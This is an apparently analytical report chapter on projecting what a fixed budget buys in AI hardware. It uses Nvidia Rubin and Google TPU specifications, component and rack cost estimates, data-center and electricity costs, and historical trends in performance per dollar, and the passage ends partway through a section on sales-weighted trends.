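# Projecting the cost and capacity of future AI hardware

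## What a hardware budget has to buy

Projecting the cost and capacity of AI hardware means estimating what a fixed sum, such as $10 billion, will buy in some future year: how many arithmetic operations per second, how much memory, and how fast a link between chips. AI companies need these estimates to plan data centers. Forecasters use them to estimate how large AI models could become, and governments that attach legal duties to models that exceed some amount of computing have to guess how soon that amount will become cheap. Hardware budgets are already large. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene data center will need $32 billion and enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

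Money on that scale pays for a complete system, whose parts come from different industries and do not rise and fall in price together. Memory is a recent example. Many older estimates had every component getting cheaper every year, but Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that the prices of all memory and storage devices surged in 2026.

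### The parts of the system

The AI model behind a chatbot is mostly a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers find good values for the weights in training, and running the finished model is called inference. Both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialized for that arithmetic. The leading examples in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series.

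Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which went into full production in 2026, shows how a system fits together. It has two logic dies at its center, thin rectangles of silicon that carry the arithmetic circuits. Together they have 336 billion transistors, according to Nvidia's technical description. Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside them. Each stack is a pile of DRAM dies. DRAM is the standard main memory of computers, and it stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. A stack of HBM4, the 2026 generation, has 2,048 data connections, so it has to be very close to the logic dies. The logic dies and memory stacks form one package, which is what people usually mean by "a chip". According to Epoch AI, HBM is the package's most expensive component.

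Two Rubin packages share a board with a CPU, a general-purpose processor that feeds them data and has up to 1.5 TB of its own, slower DRAM. A server combines such boards with power supplies and network cards. Nvidia's main product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a full rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia's specification page lists 20.7 TB of HBM and up to 54 TB of CPU memory for the rack. Both are DRAM, so when DRAM prices rise, the buyer pays more for both.

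Chips exchange data over two kinds of network. The scale-up network connects a group of chips so tightly that software can treat them almost as one machine, and the scale-out network connects these groups to each other. In the NVL72, the scale-up network is NVLink, which gives each Rubin GPU 3 TB/s. The scale-out network gives it 0.45 TB/s, less than a sixth as much. (Both figures include traffic in both directions.) Google's scale-up groups are much larger. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) reports that a group, or pod, of TPU 8t chips can hold up to 9,600, with 19.2 terabits per second (2.4 TB/s) of scale-up bandwidth per chip. Scale-out bandwidth is 400 gigabits per second (0.05 TB/s), lower by a factor of 48.

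The hardware also needs a building with a power supply and cooling. Epoch AI sorts the electricity use of AI data centers into nested layers: the GPUs, the servers that contain them, all computing equipment including the switches between servers, and the whole facility including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Costs nest in the same way. A chip price covers only the package or board, while the all-in cost covers the whole installed system, including the building. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW site, so each GPU adds the cost of 2.5 kW of site capacity.

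### The measures

A chip's computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations, mostly multiplications and additions, it can perform per second. One PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A speed figure means little without the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. Formats with more bits are more precise but take more storage and more work to process, as Epoch AI explains in the notes to its accelerator database, and developers have been moving to shorter ones. A common rule of thumb is that halving the bits doubles the speed. Nvidia lists Rubin at 4 PFLOP/s at 16 bits, 17.5 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits, so the rule holds from 8 to 4 bits, but going from 16 to 8 bits more than quadruples the speed because Nvidia optimized the chip for short formats.

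Nvidia also lists 50 PFLOP/s for 4-bit inference. This is a sparse figure, reached only when the chip can skip part of the arithmetic because some of the numbers are zero. The 35 PFLOP/s figure is dense, meaning the chip carries out every operation. The same chip can therefore be listed at 4 or 50 PFLOP/s, and comparing the 50 with an older chip's dense 16-bit figure overstates progress by more than a factor of ten. All of these are also peak speeds. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of *How To Scale Your Model* (2025) by Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips usually reach 80 to 85 percent of the claimed peak, and TPUs closer to 95 percent.

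Memory capacity, measured in bytes, determines how many chips are needed to hold a model. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up 1,000 GB. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB, so the weights alone require four of them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from or write to its memory, which is 19.2 TB/s for Rubin. Link bandwidth is the same measure for traffic between chips. Published link bandwidths can be hard to compare because some manufacturers quote bits instead of bytes (a byte is eight bits), and some add both directions together.

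Price-performance is computing speed divided by purchase price. To compare different years, an analyst first converts prices to constant dollars, multiplying each by the general price level in a reference year and dividing by the level in the year of purchase. Otherwise, inflation would lower the measured price-performance of later hardware. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. The price can be a chip price or an all-in cost, and a projection will be wrong if its trend uses one and its budget uses the other.

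### Why one number is not enough

Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported that Nvidia quietly edited the Rubin specifications in late October 2026. PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* (2026) compares the old and new figures. Memory bandwidth per GPU fell from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. Computing speed and the memory capacity of the NVL72 rack did not change, and scale-out bandwidth rose. FLOP/s per dollar does not reflect these bandwidth cuts.

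For some uses a great deal had. Suppose a single Rubin GPU runs a language model with 100 billion weights in 8-bit format, which fill 100 GB of its memory. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, a phase that engineers call decode. For each token the chip has to read every weight once and do two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. The two jobs take very different times:

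- arithmetic: 2 × 10¹¹ operations ÷ 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 0.011 milliseconds
- reading: 10¹¹ bytes ÷ 19.2 × 10¹² bytes/s ≈ 5.2 milliseconds

The chip can do both at once, so a token takes about 5.2 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for 99.8 percent of that time. A chip with twice the FLOP/s would be no faster, but the bandwidth Nvidia first announced would have cut the time to 4.5 milliseconds.

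Engineers put the comparison in operations per byte, or arithmetic intensity. To keep its arithmetic units busy, Rubin needs 17.5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 19.2 × 10¹² ≈ 911 operations for every byte it reads. The task has two to offer. The general rule goes by the name of the roofline model, and ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), a set of slides from an Argonne National Laboratory training program, states it as a minimum:

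attainable speed = min (peak speed, operations per byte × memory bandwidth)

At two operations per byte, Rubin reaches 0.04 PFLOP/s out of a peak of 17.5. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts single-user decode at one to two operations per byte in general, so the low ratio is not specific to this chip or model size.

Operators can reduce this problem by answering many users together. If the chip processes *n* tokens at a time, it uses each weight it reads for all *n* of them, so it performs 2*n* operations per byte at 8 bits. Arithmetic and reading then take equally long at about 456 tokens. The corresponding figure in *How To Scale Your Model* is about 298 for an H100 and 240 for Google's older TPU v5e, both at 16 bits. But users expect an answer within seconds, so operators cannot wait indefinitely to collect more requests. Each conversation also has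 its own store of intermediate results, the key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text. The chip has to read this cache again for every new token, and grouping users together does not reduce that reading. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that in a similar case, where every item in the batch has its own table of numbers, the chip performs about two operations per byte regardless of batch size.

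Training and prefill, the phase in which a model takes in the user's text, are different in that both process many tokens at once. Ma and Patterson describe prefill as often limited by computing speed. The same problem is worse between chips. In another of the guide's examples, a chip performs 1.97 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16 bits and sends 4.5 × 10¹⁰ bytes a second to its neighbor. It needs about 4,400 operations per byte it sends, compared with 240 per byte it reads from its own memory.

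The right amount of memory and bandwidth for a given speed therefore depends on the work. Google now builds the TPU 8t mainly for training and the TPU 8i mainly for inference. The table compares the TPU figures in heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) with Nvidia's figures for Rubin. The last two rows are ratios of figures in the other rows.

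| Per chip, 2026 | Rubin GPU | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit speed (PFLOP/s) | 35 (dense) | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 288 | 216 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 19.2 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Memory per unit of speed (GB per PFLOP/s) | 8 | 17 | 29 |
| Operations per byte needed for full speed | 1,820 | 1,930 | 1,170 |

Google's inference chip delivers fewer FLOP/s than its training chip, but it has a third more memory and about a third more bandwidth, which makes it the better one to buy for decode.

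The quantities also change at different rates from one generation to the next. ITPro reports that the TPU 8t is about 2.8 times as powerful as its predecessor, Ironwood, with the new chip's speed counted in 4-bit operations. Google Cloud reports twice the scale-up bandwidth and up to four times the scale-out bandwidth. Memory capacity grew by only 12.5 percent, and memory bandwidth fell by 11.5 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* (2026) attributes the fall to slower memory, chosen for cost and yield. A forecaster who used any one of these five figures as the overall rate of progress would have misjudged the other four.

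### From wafer to package

The cost of a chip follows from how factories make it. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the process, which begins with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon that is usually 300 mm across for advanced chips. Machines deposit a layer of material, cover it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch away the parts the pattern leaves uncovered. They repeat this cycle, over hundreds of steps in all, until the transistors and the wiring above them are complete. A process node is one generation of this technology, such as the 3 nm or 2 nm class of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips.

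The wafer goes through the factory whole, so processing it costs much the same whether it carries fifty dies or five hundred. Afterwards a separate plant cuts it into dies and tests them. The share that works is the yield, and it gives the basic formula:

cost of a working die = wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². That is enough area for 88 large dies of 800 mm² each, but only about 65 whole ones fit because rectangular dies can't fill the edge of a round wafer. If 80 percent of those work, the price of the wafer is spread over 52 good dies. Larger dies cost more because fewer fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect. This is one reason designers split a processor into smaller dies and join them afterwards.

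The joining is advanced packaging. In TSMC's CoWoS process, logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with fine wiring that connects them. The HBM arrives from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron as a finished stack, with vertical connections (through-silicon vias) running through its DRAM dies. A package that fails its final test generally takes good dies and good memory with it, so the second formula has a yield of its own:

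cost of a working package = (logic dies + HBM stacks + interposer and assembly) ÷ packaging yield

### The question in symbols

Let *B* be the budget in constant dollars and *t* the year of purchase. The buyer wants computing speed *F* in a stated number format, memory capacity *M*, memory bandwidth *W* and link bandwidth *L*. If each has a price *p* in year *t* that includes its share of server, building and power, then

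*B* = *p*<sub>F</sub>(*t*) *F* + *p*<sub>M</sub>(*t*) *M* + *p*<sub>W</sub>(*t*) *W* + *p*<sub>L</sub>(*t*) *L*

This equation is simpler than the market, where memory capacity and memory bandwidth come in the same HBM stack (about 48 GB and 1.6 TB/s per stack in Ma and Patterson's comparison of memory types), so a buyer who wants more of one mostly has to pay for the other. The equation still shows why a projection shouldn't follow the price of arithmetic, *p*<sub>F</sub>, alone. Suppose memory takes half of a system's budget and everything else takes the other half. If memory then doubles in price while everything else halves, the same system costs 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 times as much, and the budget buys 20 percent less of it, even though the price of arithmetic fell by half. A projection for any future year therefore has to determine how large *F*, *M*, *W* and *L* can be, given *B*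 and *t*, and in what proportion the buyer should take them.

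## Pricing a system today

A projection needs a price for a base year, here 2026, and the result depends heavily on which price the analyst picks. The components of an Nvidia Rubin GPU cost about $9,000. A large customer pays about $55,000 for the chip, and an owner has spent roughly $167,000 by the time it is running in a data center.

### Choosing a price

The budget equation should use the all-in cost, because *B* is the budget for everything. Many published figures are only chip prices. For example, the costs in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of AI chip shipments, are average purchase prices multiplied by chip counts.

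List prices are not much help in working out what a system costs. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts Nvidia's DGX H200, a server with eight older-generation GPUs, at about $450,000, but adds that bulk discounts and the lack of official pricing leave the true cost to Chinese buyers unknown. Analysts mostly work from supply-chain estimates and leaked quotes, which don't all cover the same thing. According to a source in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*, many of the circulating quotes are what the contract manufacturer charges, without a proper warranty.

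Google's TPUs are harder still to price, since Google has been their main user as well as their designer. Epoch AI counts what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, which excludes any profit for Google, whereas the price of a Rubin GPU includes Nvidia's profit. Once outside customers such as Anthropic buy TPUs, Epoch AI plans to use the average price across all customers. Cost projections for Google and Anthropic would therefore need different baselines for the same chip.

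The baseline is in 2026 dollars. To compare GPUs from different years, Epoch AI divides the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight and adjusts the result with a producer price index for the data industry. For future years, the analyst has to say which year's dollars the budget is in. If inflation runs at 3 percent a year, $10 billion in 2030 dollars is worth $8.9 billion in 2026 dollars.

### What the components cost

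Epoch AI used financial disclosures, supplier filings and analyst reports to estimate the cost of the HBM, logic dies, advanced packaging and remaining parts, such as the substrate and power delivery, in each AI chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It then multiplied these costs by the number of chips produced each quarter and added up the results.

| Share of component spending | Q1 2024 | Q4 2025 |
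|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% (42–62%) | 63% (54–73%) |
| Logic dies | 14% (10–20%) | 13% (9–19%) |
| Advanced packaging | 19% (12–27%) | 15% (9–22%) |
| Other parts | 15% (11–21%) | 10% (7–12%) |

The ranges in brackets are deliberately wide. They show each component's share when its cost is at one end of its 90 percent confidence interval and all the other costs are at the opposite end of theirs. The two ranges for memory overlap, so its share might not have risen. If only the cost of memory varies and the other costs stay at their central estimates, memory's share rises from 48–56 percent to 60–67 percent.

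HBM's share of component spending can grow without a rise in the price per gigabyte. Total component spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. Some of that paid for more chips, and some for more memory on each chip. The data end before the price surge of 2026 and leave out the ordinary DRAM attached to the CPUs, which has also become expensive.

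The bank UBS estimates that one Rubin GPU costs about $9,247 to make, including HBM4 and substrate, according to 中华网's *英伟达Kyber机柜显露真容 内存总量飙升至340.4TB 造价或高达4160万美元* (2026). UBS puts the Vera CPU, a much simpler chip, at $20,059, of which all but $704 is memory.

### From component cost to chip price

Nvidia charges far more for a GPU than its components cost, so a doubling in memory prices would not necessarily raise the buyer's price by 63 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports an estimate by Morgan Stanley that large cloud companies pay $55,000 per Rubin GPU. The components cost about a sixth of that. If memory makes up 63 percent of the component cost, it makes up only about a tenth of the price.

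Most of the difference is Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products sold:

price = cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. At that margin, the price is about four times the cost. The margin covers the whole company, including network equipment and older chips, so it doesn't give the margin on Rubin. UBS's figure for the cost and Morgan Stanley's figure for the price would put Rubin's margin at 83 percent, though any costs that UBS left out would lower it.

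The effect of higher memory prices on buyers depends on how Nvidia responds. The research firm Bernstein put HBM4 at about $16.60 per GB in June 2026 and expected about $53 by the time Rubin ships in large numbers in 2027, according to 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. That increase would add about $10,500 to the cost of the 288 GB on a Rubin GPU. Added to UBS's estimate, it would bring the total component cost to $19,700, with memory making up 77 percent. If Nvidia passes on only the extra cost, a $55,000 GPU becomes 19 percent more expensive. If it also earns a 75 percent margin on the extra cost, the price rises by $42,000, or 76 percent.

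Nvidia's forecasts point to something in between. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Huang, then chief executive, lowered the expected gross margin for the following year to 72–73 percent because of higher costs. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* gives the outlook for the quarter after October as 71–72 percent. A fall from 74.8 to 71.5 percent means that the cost behind every $100 of sales rises from $25.20 to $28.50. Nvidia would be absorbing part of that increase, but not necessarily all of it. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have also led the company to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. The chapter on production considers whether margins of this size will last, but a 2026 baseline has to include them because buyers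 pay them.

### From chip to rack

Bernstein also priced the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack part by part and arrived at a total of about $9.1 million. The table follows 卜's account of that estimate, and its last entry is the remainder of the total.

| Part of the rack (Bernstein, June 2026) | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| 72 Rubin GPUs, without HBM | 3.96 |
| 36 Vera CPUs, without memory | 0.18 |
| HBM4 | 1.09 |
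| CPU memory | 0.80 |
| Storage | 1.28 |
| Network | 1.27 |
| Cooling | 0.16 |
| Power supply | 0.15 |
| Other | about 0.2 |
| Total | 9.1 |

Memory and storage come to $3.2 million, more than a third of the total. A share this large is new. An earlier Bernstein breakdown, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, put the storage for a typical rack at only around $20,000, and memory manufacturers received 3 to 4 percent of what a data center cost.

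Morgan Stanley estimates that the same rack costs $7.8 million, against about $4 million for its predecessor, the GB300 NVL72. The two firms agree on the cost of the GPUs and CPUs but not on that of memory and storage, which Morgan Stanley puts at $2 million. Smaller parts also went up. Printed circuit boards rise from $35,100 to $116,730 per rack in the same estimate, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*.

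Most of the gap between $7.8 and $9.1 million arises because Bernstein's total uses its forecast HBM price for 2027. At the June 2026 price of $16.60 per GB, the 20.7 TB of HBM would cost $0.34 million instead of $1.09 million, and the rack would cost about $8.4 million, which is the better figure for a 2026 baseline. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026) gives a range of $6–9 million for a Rubin rack, which includes this figure.

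Older racks don't have a settled price either. Tom's Hardware's source quoted $2.8–3.4 million for a GB200 NVL72 and $6–6.5 million for a GB300, about 50% more than Morgan Stanley's figure. ChinaTalk's comparison prices nearly 2,200 Nvidia racks at just over $5.6 billion, or about $2.6 million each. Estimates vary even more for products that have yet to ship. In July 2026 analysts put the Rubin Ultra rack at about $21 million, according to MPAK, and a month later 中华网 reported an estimate of $41.6 million.

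The price also depends on the configuration, and a cheaper quote can be for a rack with less memory. TechNews' *記憶體太貴了！輝達正降低 Vera Rubin NV72 機櫃平台記憶體容量減少成本* (2026) reports GF Securities' estimate that Nvidia could cut the related costs of the Rubin rack by nearly half by fitting less memory. Bernstein likewise thinks Nvidia may ship racks with less CPU memory and let customers add more later.

### From rack to data center

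Analysts usually give the cost of a complete data center per gigawatt (GW) of power, but some measure server power and others measure total facility power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates $44 billion per GW of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for everything else. The same data centers cost closer to $30 billion per GW of total facility power, because some of that power doesn't reach the servers.

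Bernstein measures a site's capacity by its total facility power, of which the racks use about 78 percent. A Vera Rubin rack draws 220 kW, so one GW is enough for about 3,557 racks. The racks cost $32.3 billion, and the land, the building and the electrical and mechanical equipment cost another $15 billion. The total is $47.3 billion, up from $40.5 billion for the Blackwell generation. It is also more than 50 percent higher than Epoch AI's $30 billion on the same basis, because the racks are newer and memory costs more.

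The $15 billion is harder to assign to a single rack because estimates of the number of racks per GW differ. Bernstein's figure of 3,557 racks gives $4.2 million each. Nvidia's planning figure of 40,000 GPUs per 100 MW implies 5,556 racks per GW, or $2.7 million each. Bernstein may be using the rack's maximum power draw and Nvidia a lower operating limit. Adding a middle value of $3.5 million to the $8.4 million for the rack gives an all-in cost of about $12 million per rack, or $167,000 per GPU.

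An estimate called "all-in" can still include too little for this layer. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, put the all-in cost of an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, at about $45,000. A comment below the essay splits a similar total into $33,800 for the server, $8,200 for the network and a few thousand for the rest, based on $500 million for the land, buildings, cooling and power of a site with 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that a facility needs roughly twice the power of its chips, so such a site would draw about 140 MW. At Bernstein's $15 billion per GW, the same items would cost about $2.1 billion.

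### Electricity and equipment life

An owner also has to run the system. Epoch AI has modeled the yearly cost of a typical US data center with 1 GW of computing equipment, all of it GB200 NVL72 racks. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the cost of building it as $38 billion and the cost of running it as $0.9 billion a year. To put the two on the same footing, the model multiplies each purchase by a capital recovery factor, the fixed yearly payment that would repay one dollar with interest over the life of the equipment:

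capital recovery factor = *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)<sup>−*n*</sup>)

where *r* is the cost of capital and *n* the life in years. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and network and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. The total is $8.5 billion a year.

Electricity is a small part of it. The model assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kWh, average use at 71 percent of capacity, and a power usage effectiveness (the ratio of facility power to computing power) of 1.14. The yearly bill is then

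10⁶ kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

or 7 percent of the total. The life of the equipment matters much more. If servers last seven years, the data center costs about $7 billion a year, and if they last three, about $13 billion. The difference is ten times the electricity bill.

Bernstein reaches a similar conclusion with a higher electricity price. At 15 cents per kWh and full load, electricity for 1 GW costs $1.3 billion a year, compared with $7.9 billion in depreciation. Bernstein calculates depreciation by dividing $47.3 billion by six years, which assumes the building wears out as fast as the servers and leaves out interest. With Epoch AI's factors, the same purchase would cost about $9.7 billion a year, and electricity would be an even smaller share of the total.

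The price of electricity therefore hardly changes how many chips $10 billion buys, but a shortage of power can restrict how many a company installs. With only 100 MW available, a company can install 26,000 to 40,000 Rubin GPUs, depending on whether it uses Bernstein's power figures or Nvidia's. That takes only about half of a $10 billion budget, and the company can't use the rest to install more until it gets more power. Epoch AI's model assumes that the grid supplies all the power, and an owner who has to build a power plant pays more for the facility.

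In that situation, speed per watt is the useful measure. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the efficiency of leading chips had doubled every two years, and gave 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt at 16 bits for the H100. At 40% a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 3.8 over the four years from the H100 to Rubin. For a whole site, with the H100's power doubled to cover overheads, the actual gain is a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 at 16 bits and 3 to 5 at 8 bits, so Rubin is on trend only at 8 bits.

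Nvidia advertises a much larger gain, roughly ten times more tokens per megawatt than the Grace Blackwell rack, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*. Token output depends on more than arithmetic speed, so the factor of ten doesn't belong in a projection of FLOP/s.

Electricity also affects when an owner should retire old chips. An H100 draws 1.4 kW including overheads, so it uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at full load, and it provides 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits. The same speed from new Rubin racks costs about $9,000 a year, including the purchase price, so keeping the H100 is cheaper as long as there is spare power. Bernstein expects operators to remove old GPUs only where power or space runs out.

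### Buying or renting

The same yearly costs give a minimum rental price. With Epoch AI's factors, a Vera Rubin rack costs about $2.0 million a year, its share of the building about $0.45 million, and running it about $0.2 million. The total, divided by 72 GPUs and 8,760 hours, is about $4.20 per GPU-hour. A cloud company has to charge more because some hours go unsold and it wants a profit.

At $4.20 an hour, $10 billion would rent about 270,000 GPUs for a year or buy about 60,000. A buyer can keep using the hardware after the year ends, but also has to pay to run it. "$10 billion of computing" can mean either option, and their total speeds differ by a factor of 4.5. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

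### What $10 billion buys in 2026

The choice of price changes the result for a purchase by a factor of three:

| Price used (Rubin, 2026) | Per GPU | GPUs for $10 billion | FLOP/s at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip only, without HBM | $55,000 | 182,000 | 7.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Complete rack | $117,000 | 86,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁰ |
| All-in | $167,000 | 60,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |

At the all-in cost, the budget buys about 833 racks. The other quantities follow from the rack count and Nvidia's specifications. The low end of the range uses Bernstein's estimate of $13.3 million per rack, including the building. The high end uses $10.5 million per rack, based on Morgan Stanley's rack price and Nvidia's power planning.

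| $10 billion of Vera Rubin NVL72, all-in, 2026 | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 60,000 | 54,000–69,000 |
| Speed at 16 bits (FLOP/s) | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.2–2.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Speed at 8 bits (FLOP/s) | 1.05 × 10²¹ | 0.95–1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Speed at 4 bits, dense (FLOP/s) | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 1.9–2.4 × 10²¹ |
| HBM capacity (PB) | 17 | 16–20 |
| Memory bandwidth (PB/s) | 1,150 | 1,040–1,320 |
| Scale-up bandwidth (PB/s) | 180 | 162–206 |
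| Scale-out bandwidth (PB/s) | 27 | 24–31 |

A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB. The speeds are peak values, and the link bandwidths count both directions. The scale-up bandwidth is 216 TB/s per rack, based on Nvidia's lowered specification, instead of the 260 TB/s in Wccftech's *Here’s a Look at One of the World’s Most Complex AI Systems*.

A buyer with a private offer for TPUs can calculate the all-in cost per chip below which they are a better buy than Rubin. Google's TPU 8t has 36 percent of Rubin's 4-bit speed, so it offers more arithmetic per dollar if it costs less than about $60,000. It has 75 percent of Rubin's memory, so it offers more memory per dollar if it costs less than $125,000. For the TPU 8i, the inference chip, the limits are $48,000 for arithmetic and $167,000 for memory.

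The 2025 essay provides a check on the baseline. It put the all-in cost of a GB200 NVL72 at about $4 million per rack, with 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip at 16 bits. At that price, $10 billion would buy 2,500 racks with 180,000 chips and 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, nearly twice the 2026 baseline. Most of the gap reflects a real difference in performance per dollar. A Rubin GPU is 1.6 times as fast as a GB200 chip at 16 bits, but its rack costs three times as much, so the same budget would buy 4.5 × 10²⁰ × 1.6 ÷ 3 = 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

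The $4 million figure was somewhat low, however. Tom's Hardware's source said the GB200 rack itself costs $2.8–3.4 million, and Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the data center adds $14 for every $30 of computing hardware. If both are right, the all-in cost is $4.1–5.0 million, and the budget buys 3.6–4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The rack prices are 2026 quotes, so a buyer who needs 16-bit arithmetic would still get at least 50 percent more FLOP/s from GB200 racks than from Rubin, provided Nvidia will sell them. At 8 bits, where a GB200 chip is about twice as fast as at 16, Rubin provides 20 to 45 percent more.

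## Extending the trend in performance per dollar

The simplest way to project from the 2026 baseline to a later year is to assume that performance per dollar will keep growing at its past rate. This top-down projection treats the system as a whole, regardless of which component improves. It needs only the annual growth rate, but published estimates of recent growth range from 15 to 58 percent. After four years, $10 billion would buy 1.7 times as much performance as it does now at the lowest rate, and 6.3 times as much at the highest.

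### Fitting the line

Let *P*(*t*) be the performance per dollar in year *t*. If it grows by the same percentage every year, its logarithm lies on a straight line:

ln *P*(*t*) = *a* + *b t*

An analyst collects chips with a known speed, price and date, plots the logarithm of each chip's FLOP/s per dollar against the date, and finds the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. The slope *b* gives the annual growth rate *g* and the doubling time:

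*g* = e<sup>*b*</sup> − 1

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ *b*

A slope of 0.40, for example, means growth of 49 percent a year and a doubling time of 1.7 years. The projection then multiplies today's capacity by the accumulated growth:

capacity in year *t* = capacity in 2026 × (1 + *g*)<sup>*t* − 2026</sup>

The fit also produces a confidence interval for *g*, but it reflects only how precisely the data determine the past rate. Accounting for the chance that the rate will change requires the forecast-error formula in the chapter on earlier estimates.

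### Measurements since 2017

For about 25 years, computing had become ten times cheaper every four years, and many AI forecasts assumed that this would continue. AI Impacts' *Recent Trend in the Cost of Computing* (2017) checked this assumption against launch prices and peak speeds of GPUs and similar processors. It found that performance per dollar for the cheapest computing was improving tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. A second dataset, from the benchmark company Passmark, put the figure at 12 years. Grace (2017), who summarized the work, called the data "a real mess". An error of a factor of three in one price can hide all the progress made over five years, though it hardly matters over several decades.

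Three years later, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) found that performance per dollar improved tenfold every 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, every 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and every 5 years for 16-bit multiply-adds, the operation that neural networks mostly use.

In 2022, Epoch AI merged two datasets to cover 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that performance per dollar at 32-bit precision had doubled every 2.46 years (95 percent interval 2.24 to 2.72). Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, found a similar rate. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied only Nvidia's data center GPUs and found faster growth at 16-bit precision.

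*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied complete machines. It found that between 2019 and 2025, the 16-bit speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. Dividing these factors shows that speed per dollar grew about 32 percent a year.

| Study | Data | Number format | Growth per year |
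|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Cheapest GPUs per FLOP/s, to 2017 | 32-bit | 15–26% |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | GPUs at the prices buyers paid, 2011–2020 (16-bit from 2015) | 32-bit | 15% |
| | | 16-bit | 26% |
| | | 16-bit multiply-add | 58% |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 16-bit | 32% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data center GPUs at launch prices, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% |
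| | | 16-bit | 41% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | Adjusted for bits | 49% |

### The chips that buyers chose

Most of these studies give every chip model the same weight, whether its maker sold a thousand or a million. Epoch AI's 2026 study weights 24 chips by their sales. For each quarter *Q*, it divides the total performance of all chips sold by the total amount spent on them:

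*P*(*Q*) = Σ TPP<sub>*i*</sub> *n*<sub>*i*</sub>(*Q*) ÷ Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> *n*<sub>*i*</sub>(*Q*)

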